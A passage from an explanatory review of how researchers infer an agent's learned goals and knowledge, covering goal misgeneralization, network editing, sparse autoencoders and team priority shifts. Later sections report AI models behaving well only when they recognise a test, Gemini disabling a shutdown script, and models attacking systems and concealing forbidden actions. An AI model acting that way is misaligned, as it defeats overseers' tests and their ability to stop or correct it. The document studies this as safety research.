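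A finding about the policy network is therefore weak evidence about the full engine unless the assessor also knows the search budget and how good the value estimates are. The engine still fails nearly half of the forgotten puzzles when it can search eight positions, but fewer than one in a hundred when it can search 2,048. Tests need to use the same search budget the agent will have when deployed, which may be small if it has to act quickly.

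Many agents act without any such search, and Sandmann and colleagues argue that nothing would then correct an override before the agent acts. They cite studies of language models in which middle layers held the right answer but later layers overrode it, influenced by false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user. They also suggest that reinforcement learning may rarely correct an override in a model that reasons in words, because if the override prevents every success, there is nothing to reinforce. They have not tested this, and it is still unknown whether such overrides affect, for example, mathematical reasoning.

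## Finding out what goal an agent has learned

An agent can know its surroundings well and act on that knowledge but still pursue the wrong goal, as the warehouse robot would if it had learned to reach the yellow sign instead of the loading dock. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible in a new situation, because an agent with the wrong goal can use all its skill to pursue it.

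In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but the agent earns little of it once conditions change. This is different from the problem of a badly chosen reward, as with the vacuum cleaner that ejected its dust, which was earning exactly the reward its designers had set.

### Why reward does not fix the goal

A training algorithm receives the reward only as a number. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, each action changes the weights by

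(step size) × (reward that followed the action) × (the change in weights that makes the action more likely)

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the dock, and the sign always hangs there. If the designers had rewarded reaching the sign instead, every number in the training calculation would have been the same, so the same starting weights and random choices would have produced an identical network. So neither the training record nor the final score can show which of the two goals the robot has learned.

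Watching the robot under training conditions doesn't help either. Langosco and colleagues describe the inference from behaviour to goal with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose an assessor starts out thinking the robot is equally likely to be seeking the dock or the sign. Both goals would lead to the same behaviour in training, so the odds are still 1 to 1 after a million episodes. Then someone moves the sign, and the robot follows it. If a robot seeking the sign would do this 90% of the time and a robot seeking the dock 5% of the time, that one episode moves the odds to 18 to 1 in favour of the sign.

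When more than one goal fits the reward, factors such as the design of the network and the training algorithm determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that depend on simpler features, or that they achieve more often than the rewarded one. In one of their games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was carrying.

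The right goal is not always obvious. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked its way to the gem. The agent had never had to choose between colour and shape in training, so its designers could call this a mistake only if they had meant it to seek lines rather than yellow things.

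### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them.

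Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still avoided the hazards and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

The share of coins collected can hide this failure, because an agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it ran straight past the coin instead of seeking it out. To account for accidental hits, Langosco and colleagues used a baseline of how often an agent would touch the coin if it could not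 see it.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and more random levels helped further. In those levels, an agent that ran past the coin lost its reward, so pursuing the two goals no longer earned the same reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

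A little variety in training is not always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, placing it either in the upper right corner or somewhere in a region around that corner. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still relied on its usual location until the region was quite large. Designers therefore have to test which goal an agent has learned, even after varying its training.

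### Two wrong goals in one agent

The CoinRun results also fit a goal other than "move right": the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

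The agent's value function, by contrast, gave much higher estimates at the end of the level than elsewhere, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent passed through the wall, then fell as it moved on. The value function had learned to assign high value to the wall and the policy had learned to move right, but neither had learned to favour the coin.

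An assessor who tried to read this agent's goal from its value function would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stay at the wall. The value function seems an obvious place to look for a goal inside the network because it estimates future reward.

### Making the agent blind to a hazard

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had already studied the internals of a CoinRun network in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). They traced which objects the network detected in the image and how these affected its output. They then edited the network to make the agent blind to particular hazards.

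The edits also tested the analysis. If the researchers had identified the right part of the network, the edited agent should fail because of the hazard it could no longer detect, and not become worse at everything. They checked which hazards caused the edited agents to fail, and the results supported the analysis. This is better evidence than a convincing picture of what a neuron responds to, because the failures could have shown that the analysis was wrong.

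However, the test examined only what the agent avoids, not what it seeks. In the original CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so an agent would pass the test whether it sought the coin or the end of the level. Hilton and colleagues also proposed that agents become easier to interpret as their training environments become more varied, and found some support for this by comparing interpretability with how well agents coped with new levels. If they are right, more varied training would both separate possible goals and make the network easier to interpret.

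### Redirecting the maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the goal in one of the maze networks that Langosco's team had trained, which had 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. In training, the cheese had always been in the 5×5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right corner.

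Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid laid out like the maze. The researchers inspected the channels by eye and picked out 11 with high activations where the cheese was. To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels mainly carry the cheese's location, this should matter little when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes and much more when it is not. The researchers looked at the agent's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed that move in 11% of cases when the cheese locations matched and 40% when they differed. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry a little other information.

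Next they tried to choose the agent's destination. They set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, to 5.5, and the agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured success as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the way to the chosen square. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. An agent that took each correct step with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time.

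Squares far from the path to the top right corner were harder to target. Placing real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

They also steered the agent by adding or subtracting patterns of activations. The "cheese vector" is the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. The "top-right vector" is the difference in activations when the maze extends further up towards the corner. Some of these edits worked as intended, and others had no effect. The table separates what the researchers expected from what they learned only by looking at the results.

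| Finding | When it was clear |
|---|---|
| Eleven channels track the cheese | Afterwards, by looking at activations |
| Replacing these channels matters more when the cheese is in a different place | Predicted, and confirmed |
| Editing one activation redirects the agent | Predicted, and partly confirmed; the value 5.5 came from trial and error on one maze |
| Subtracting the cheese vector makes the agent seek cheese less | Intended, and confirmed |
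| Adding the cheese vector has no effect | Found in the test, and unexplained |
| Adding the top-right vector draws the agent to the corner | Intended, and confirmed |
| Subtracting the top-right vector has no effect | A surprise, and unexplained |
| Both successful edits work at the same time | A surprise |

The successful predictions are good evidence that the agent uses its representation of the cheese to choose where to go. The failed predictions show that much about the agent's goals is still unknown. Someone who fully understood those goals should have been able to predict that pushing in one direction would work and pushing in the other would not.

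### Internal change while behaviour stays the same

An assessor usually examines a finished agent, but its goal may have changed during training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) tracks such changes in a small agent, a mouse looking for cheese on an open 11×11 grid. The layer sizes listed in the paper add up to about 197,000 weights, roughly an eighteenth as many as the maze network has. In the main experiments, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest.

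The agent typically went through three stages, with fairly sudden changes between them:

1. It moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was.
2. It went to the top left corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese was on the way.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

If training had stopped during the second stage, the agent would have had the wrong goal, and a test with the cheese in the corner would not have revealed it.

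The researchers explain the order of the stages as a trade-off between performance and simplicity. They measure performance by regret, G, which is how far the agent's average reward falls short of the best possible. They measure complexity by the local learning coefficient, λ. Roughly, λ is low when many nearby settings of the weights would perform almost as well. They proved that, under certain conditions, an idealised learner that has seen n episodes favours the solution with the lowest value of

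nG + λ ln n

Suppose that going to the corner has a regret 0.1 higher than going to the cheese, but a complexity 200 lower. The corner policy wins as long as 0.1n is less than 200 ln n, which is true up to about 19,800 episodes. After that, the cheese policy wins. If the cheese is always in the corner, the two policies have the same regret, and the simpler one wins however long training lasts. This makes precise the idea that agents learn the simpler of two goals when the reward can't separate them. But the proof applies to an idealised learner, and it is an open question how closely ordinary training follows it.

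The experiments fit the theory. Across 25 training runs, estimated complexity averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. During the third stage it fell gradually in every run, so the network was still reorganising even though the agent's behaviour hardly changed.

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, used the same network design to find out what was changing. A susceptibility measures how much the complexity of one part of the network would change if a particular starting position became slightly more common. Positions with similar susceptibilities may rely on the network in similar ways.

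In the first stage, the agent ignores the cheese, yet the susceptibilities already distinguish positions where the cheese is reachable from most others. The researchers see this as a latent understanding of the environment. It could also result from calculating the susceptibilities from regret, since the agent can earn a reward at that stage only from positions where the cheese is reachable.

A more convincing result came from a small group of positions that stood out among those where the agent earned nothing. In these, the cheese is next to the top left corner and the mouse is along one of the two walls that meet there. The researchers predicted that the agent needed these positions to learn to seek cheese everywhere. To test this, they removed about 20 such positions, out of 14,520 possible ones, from training. As a control, they removed the mirror-image positions around the opposite corner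 in other runs.

| Training | Reached the third stage by update 5,000 | Reached it by the end |
|---|---|---|
| All positions (105 runs) | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Mirror-image positions removed (100 runs) | 37.0% | 89.0% |
| Predicted positions removed (100 runs) | 18.0% | 67.0% |

An internal measurement taken while the agent still ignored the cheese therefore identified experiences that affected which goal it later learned. The agent's behaviour at that point showed no sign of this.

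Later measurements were harder to interpret. Early in the third stage, the susceptibilities fell into two clusters, as if the network handled some directions to the cheese more simply than others. The agent moved well in all of them, and the clusters merged as training continued. To check these differences, Elliott and colleagues used steering, measuring how hard they had to push the activations before the agent stopped walking towards the cheese. In agents trained with the cheese in random places, the directions that stood out took more steering in 76% of 79 runs.

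By the end of training, the susceptibilities singled out such directions in only 2 of 97 runs. But the directions that had stood out earlier were still harder to steer, and the average difference had grown from 0.076 to 0.127. The two measures therefore give conflicting evidence about whether the network had come to treat all directions alike. Agents that had skipped the corner-seeking stage also showed more of this unevenness than those that had gone through it, the opposite of what the researchers would expect if it were left over from that stage.

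These papers show that an agent's network can change while its behaviour stays the same. They do not show that the agent's goal changed too, since the third-stage agents went to the cheese throughout. The method is also far from ready for routine use. Each complexity estimate took about five hours on a graphics processor, and the researchers could calculate regret exactly only because the grid has so few positions. They suggest applying the method to language models trained with reinforcement learning, but that would require a way to estimate regret with much less computing.

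### One goal or many tendencies

All of this assumes that an agent has a goal to find. A network might instead have many tendencies, triggered by different situations, with nothing that ranks or unifies them. The agent would then have no single goal, and searching for one could produce a neat but false account.

The maze agent provides the best evidence for this view. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,200 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be 71.4% accurate. A simple formula using three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy in mazes held back for testing. Cheese that was close in a straight line attracted the agent more, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. They conclude that the agent pursues several goals depending on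 context, and that seeing cheese nearby activates one of them.

An agent whose behaviour depends on context may still have a single goal. A person who wants lunch may choose one café or another depending on which is closer. An agent that valued both the cheese and the corner, and preferred shorter trips, would also switch between them. It is harder to explain this way why straight-line distance affects the agent's choice, because walls make that distance a poor guide to the length of the trip. But the agent may estimate route lengths badly. The formula also gets more than one maze in six wrong, so it leaves much of the agent's behaviour unexplained.

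The edits give the objection some further support. Researchers could weaken the pull of the cheese and strengthen the pull of the corner at the same time without one edit interfering with the other, as we would expect if the two tendencies were partly separate. In CoinRun, the policy and the value function favoured different things. The Sokoban agent seemed to prefer short routes, but it chose a longer route when the researchers gave it a head start on both.

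Even the CoinRun agent may not have a goal in any strong sense, since "move right" could be a habit. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares how well a recorded path fits an agent pursuing some goal with how well it fits a device following fixed rules. On paths they constructed in a small grid, the test correctly classified a path that competently pursued the wrong goal as an agent's, and one that wandered after an unfamiliar start as a device's. They acknowledge that having only these two categories is restrictive, and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

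The networks in these experiments are small and each learned one narrow task, so we can't infer from them whether a more capable agent would have more unified goals. An assessor can still make useful predictions without settling that question. One such prediction is "It goes to the cheese when the cheese is close, and otherwise often heads for the corner". An assessor can test this in new mazes, and it is more useful than "it wants cheese" for deciding where to use the agent.

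## Finding knowledge that no one thought to look for

In the experiments so far, researchers chose what to look for, such as a check, a box's route or the position of the cheese. A network may also hold knowledge that no one has named. To find it, researchers need to break the activations down into meaningful parts without deciding in advance what those parts are. Many single neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, so they may not be the right parts to use.

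### Three features in two neurons

AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a well-known neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, one possible explanation for it. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

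Suppose the warehouse robot has to store three features in two activations. It can place their directions 120° apart:

- person: (1, 0)
- forklift: (−0.5, 0.87)
- spill: (−0.5, −0.87)

When only a person is present, the activations are (1, 0). A later layer can calculate each feature's value by multiplying the activations by the matching numbers in that feature's direction and adding the results. This gives 1 for the person and −0.5 for each of the others. Replacing negative numbers with zero gives the correct values, 1 for the person and 0 for the others.

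When a person and a forklift are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the same method gives a reading of half strength for each. When all three are present, the directions cancel to (0, 0), the same as for an empty aisle. The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret. The first neuron, for example, has the same activation, −0.5, for a forklift and a spill.

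Packing more features into the same neurons makes the features easier to confuse. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* fits five concepts into two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together could be mistaken for "apple".

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network uses superposition, researchers have to recover the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features:

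x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant list, d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i is how active that feature is, which is never negative. Training adjusts the directions and the calculation of each f_i to minimise

‖x − (b + Σ f_i d_i)‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, with weight λ. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making them longer and the f_i smaller.

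The robot's activations show why the penalty matters. With b = 0, the list f = (1, 0, 0) reproduces (1, 0) exactly. So does (2, 1, 1), because equal amounts of all three features cancel. With λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.4, so training favours the first list, which correctly represents one person. The penalty also introduces a small error, because the total is lowest when the person feature is 0.95 rather than 1.

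Applying this method to an agent takes five steps:

1. Run the agent in many situations and record the activations of one layer.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on them, with many more features than the layer has activations.
3. Collect the situations in which each feature is most active, and have a person or a language model write a label for it.
4. Check whether the label predicts when the feature is active in new situations, including when it is only weakly active.
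5. Remove or strengthen the feature while the agent runs, and check whether its behaviour changes as the label predicts. Do the same with other features for comparison.

A good average score for the labels can be misleading because, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out, the average gives a rare feature as much weight as one that is always active. Suppose that 990 features have clear labels and are each active in 0.1% of situations, while ten have no clear meaning and are each active in half. Clear labels then cover 99% of the features, but in an average situation about one clear feature and five unclear ones are active. Smith and colleagues therefore tried weighting each score by how often the feature is active.

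The fifth step gives mixed results too. In Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Conmy and Nanda found a single feature for anger that steered a small language model better than an existing anger vector did. Their results for weddings were less clear. A feature with a convincing label can still have little effect on behaviour. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model.

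### A game with a known hidden rule

No one has a list of the true features of a large network, so it is hard to say whether an autoencoder has found them. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore studied a reinforcement learning agent in a game where they knew what it had to work out. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent puts objects into four buckets, and a rule that it never sees determines whether the game accepts each move. Every episode used one of two rules:

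| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The agent is a transformer with six layers. It first learned to make legal moves by imitating a program, then trained by reinforcement learning for 10,000 episodes. Its input includes up to eight earlier moves and their results. The two rules assign each shape to different buckets, so one move is enough to tell them apart. In the episodes that Tan and colleagues show, the agent tries one rule and switches if the game rejects the move. In one episode, it put a triangle in bucket 2, the game rejected the move, and it then put a triangle in bucket 3.

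Tan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the finished agent. For each shape and bucket, they selected the features for which the agent was choosing that shape or bucket at least 80% of the time when the feature was active. They then counted the selected features as a group, which was active if any of its features was.

| Concept | Cases of the concept in which the group was active | Active cases in which the concept was present |
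|---|---|---|
| Chosen shape (average of four) | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Chosen bucket (average of four) | 100% | 51.3% |

The bucket groups never missed a case, but nearly half of their alarms were false. This can happen even though each feature is at least 80% reliable. Suppose four features are all active in the same 80 true cases, and each is also active in 20 false cases of its own. Each is right 80% of the time, but the group is active in 80 true cases and 80 false ones.

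Some individual features were easy to describe. One was active at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle in bucket 1. Those moves succeeded about half the time, as we would expect if the agent were guessing between two rules. Another was active when the agent put a square in bucket 2, and those moves were consistently correct. Each description is based on the 64 decisions in which the feature was most active, so it may not hold when the feature is less active.

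The autoencoder recovered the agent's choices more clearly than the rule. The scores cover shapes and buckets, which are both parts of the move the agent is about to make. Tan and colleagues had also added a training term that rewarded features for predicting the agent's scores for its possible moves, so it is less surprising that the features matched those moves. The two single features are consistent with the agent following a rule, but also with the simpler description "about to put a circle in bucket 1". A feature for rule 2 itself would be active whatever shape the agent was handling.

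Tan and colleagues used the autoencoder only to analyse saved activations, so the study also lacks a causal test. A researcher could activate the supposed features for rule 2 during an episode under rule 1 and see whether the agent puts the next star in bucket 3 instead of bucket 1.

### Losing to a simple probe

Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could be used to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, an open language model. Some of the requests contained jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's refusals. The researchers trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They expected a probe that used only a few meaningful features to work well on the new data, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

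| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on all the activations | Nearly perfect, even on the new sources and jailbreaks |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training examples |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Fitted the training examples, but did distinctly worse on the new ones |

Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information. An assessor who examined only the features could miss that information.

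Other tests gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders even at some tasks that had seemed to suit autoencoders, such as spotting poor data. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that probes built on autoencoders did not consistently beat the alternatives in difficult conditions.

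The interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputes what these experiments show. He thinks they test whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts. That could be false, so even an autoencoder that broke activations down perfectly might not produce probes that generalise better. Another reader suggested that the model's concept may differ slightly from the human idea of harmful intent. A probe trained on human labels would then match those labels better, while the autoencoder's feature might describe the model better.

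Smith and colleagues accept that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, but they conclude that if a linear probe finds a useful direction and an autoencoder doesn't, the autoencoder is the wrong tool for that job. They did use the autoencoder's features to discover that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a request ended in a bracket, and they corrected this before comparing the probes.

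Nanda (2025) argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations researchers did not expect, but do worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want. Most of these results fit that distinction. In the warehouse, an assessor who is worried about people in the aisle should train a probe. An assessor who doesn't know why the robot sometimes stops could look at which autoencoder features are active when it stops, then test any promising explanation with a probe and an intervention.

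Marks sees another use for features. Sometimes no data can separate two things a network might be computing, such as what is true and what the user believes is true. The dock and the yellow sign are a similar case, as long as the sign never moves. If researchers could recognise the features for each, they could remove the unwanted ones without examples that separate the two. Marks and his colleagues did something like this to stop a classifier relying on gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, which he says makes him less confident that the method will work on harder problems.

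### Chess concepts that people may not have

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for unnamed knowledge in AlphaZero using a method other than sparse autoencoders. McGrath and colleagues had already found many human chess concepts in the program, but it plays better than any human, so it may also have concepts that people lack. Schut and colleagues used both the network and its search to look for concepts that explain a plan, meaning a deliberate sequence of moves.

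They represent each concept as a vector v in the activations of one layer. To find it, they solve

minimise Σ |v_i|, subject to the conditions that define the concept

For a plan, the conditions can require v to score higher on positions in the line AlphaZero chose than on positions in a line it rejected. Suppose a layer has three activations, two such comparisons give differences of (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 1), and v must score at least 1 on both. Both (0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 2) meet these conditions, but the method selects the first because the absolute values of its entries have a smaller sum (0.5 rather than 3). The method therefore looks for the smallest amount of information that accounts for AlphaZero's choices, and no one has to name the concept beforehand.

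Many vectors found this way could be useless or already familiar to people, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first kept only teachable concepts, meaning those that another AI agent with no prior knowledge of them could learn and use in a task. The second kept only new concepts, meaning those containing information found in the activations from AlphaZero's own games but not in those from human games. They rule out less variety in the human games as an explanation for this difference, because the human positions covered a wider range than AlphaZero's.

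The novelty filter depends on what people have played, which doesn't fully reflect what they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely use it. AlphaZero may also reach unusual positions in which a familiar idea produces unfamiliar activations.

The researchers then turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four of the world's best grandmasters. The players tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of each concept, and then took another test. In one example, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, which Schut and colleagues describe as the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

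All four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying the examples than before. Their comments suggested they understood and appreciated its plans. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero often combines known ideas in ways that go against traditional principles, perhaps because it never learned which ideas are supposed to matter in which positions.

This is encouraging evidence that people can learn from a network's unnamed knowledge, but only four players took part, and a couple of lucky guesses could noticeably change a player's score. Some of the improvement may also come from practice with AlphaZero's style, or from learning to distrust the obvious move, rather than from the concept itself. Because the score measures agreement with AlphaZero, a player who learned one of its mistakes would also appear to improve.

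The method would be harder to use in an assessment. The grandmasters already understood chess extremely well, so they could learn from examples without anyone having to put the concepts into words. An assessor usually needs a description precise enough to predict where an agent will fail. Schut and colleagues provide part of such a description by linking the new concepts to concepts that people had already labelled. Like a linear probe, their method can miss knowledge that the network does not store as a direction in its activations.

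### How much of a network can people read?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, drew wide attention with an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. He says that the famous examples of superposition were mistakes, including one he had helped find.

That example came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a feature for cars that seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other example. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology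 Review*, he now thinks the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape they share.

In his main experiment, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and says they were all broadly readable. In versions with fewer neurons, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. Superposition would instead predict that a network short of neurons combines unrelated things.

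His evidence for language models is more preliminary. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job, often with small related extras, and about 7% have two related jobs. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model, even by its most generous measure.

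These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows related offshoots as it learns. The history explains how the neuron's responses are related, but someone who labelled it "iy" from a few examples would not predict its response to the phrase. He also says that the percentages change with how weak an activation researchers count, and he warns against relying too heavily on a single number.

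A later Goodfire study found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations from a language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, according to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). Weak activations therefore matter little on average. But an average over ordinary text can hide a large effect in rare situations, which worry assessors most.

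Other researchers were less convinced by the essay. The same news summary gives three of their replies:

- Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at below 0.01%, and wrote that the essay leaves the public with unrealistic ideas about the field.
- Chris Potts, of Stanford University, considered it hardly more than a hunch, and said the underlying problems are as hard as they were before.
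- Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

Hilton and Cammarata had worked together on the CoinRun network described earlier, so they know each other's methods well. Their figures contradict each other less than they seem to, because Cammarata is counting neurons whose role someone can describe, while Hilton is talking about how much people understand of how the model works. Knowing what activates each neuron does not explain how thousands of them combine to produce a decision. Suppose a decision depends on 20 neurons, and researchers have a 90% chance of understanding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they understand all 20 is only 12%, and they would still have to work out how the neurons interact.

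Cammarata accepts part of this criticism. He told *MIT Technology Review* that his findings are not a full solution and that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

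The retrained InceptionV1 seriously challenges the idea that networks must tangle unrelated concepts. It does not settle the matter for agents, since the evidence comes from image and language models. Some small agents fit his view: Taufeeque and colleagues could read most of the Sokoban network's channels directly. But those channels are laid out like the puzzle, which makes them unusually easy to read. Even there, the researchers had to intervene on the connections between channels to explain how the agent chose its route.

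### Two teams change their priorities

Even before Cammarata's essay appeared, one of the best-known interpretability teams had turned away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, says that the team had been disappointed by the progress of that work, both its own and other people's. It gives several reasons why a near-complete account still seems far out of reach:

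- Networks may spread features over several layers as well as over several neurons.
- Language-model agents use tools and act over many steps, so there is much more to explain than a single pass through the network.
- Sparse autoencoders leave a significant error in their reconstructions, and the error shows no sign of going away.
- Other parts of a network can make up for a part that researchers remove, which makes interventions harder to interpret.

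The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to reduce the reconstruction error while keeping few features active. It came to think this was a poor measure of progress, because no one could say what a smaller error would let people do. It now recommends proxy tasks, which have a clear result and stand in for a problem that researchers expect to face with future models. In one, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and others try to discover it. Sparse autoencoders have helped with this, although Marks notes that searching the model's training data by meaning also worked well.

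The case the team found most persuasive came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a vector for "this is a test" from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without needing to understand the rest of the model, and it worked at least as well as features from sparse autoencoders.

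Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without access to its activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes an investigation of why Google's Gemini model sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. They tested this explanation by changing the instructions to state clearly that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied.

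Some readers objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that researchers who demand a useful result within weeks will miss them. The team concedes this might be true and says its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do. It still calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several, and argues only that the next researcher joining the field would probably achieve more with a practical problem.

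Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts. The team now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. One reason for the change is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what drove those decisions. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less.

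The team is therefore concentrating on detecting misaligned intentions that a model does not state, and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research into how models think and generalise, and is still developing sparse autoencoders. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and presents a new version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

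## Reading the unstated reasoning of language-model agents

Unlike a chess network, a language-model agent usually writes out its reasoning before it acts, and an assessor can read that text without access to the weights. The text explains the agent's decision only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the decision.

### How training shapes what an agent writes

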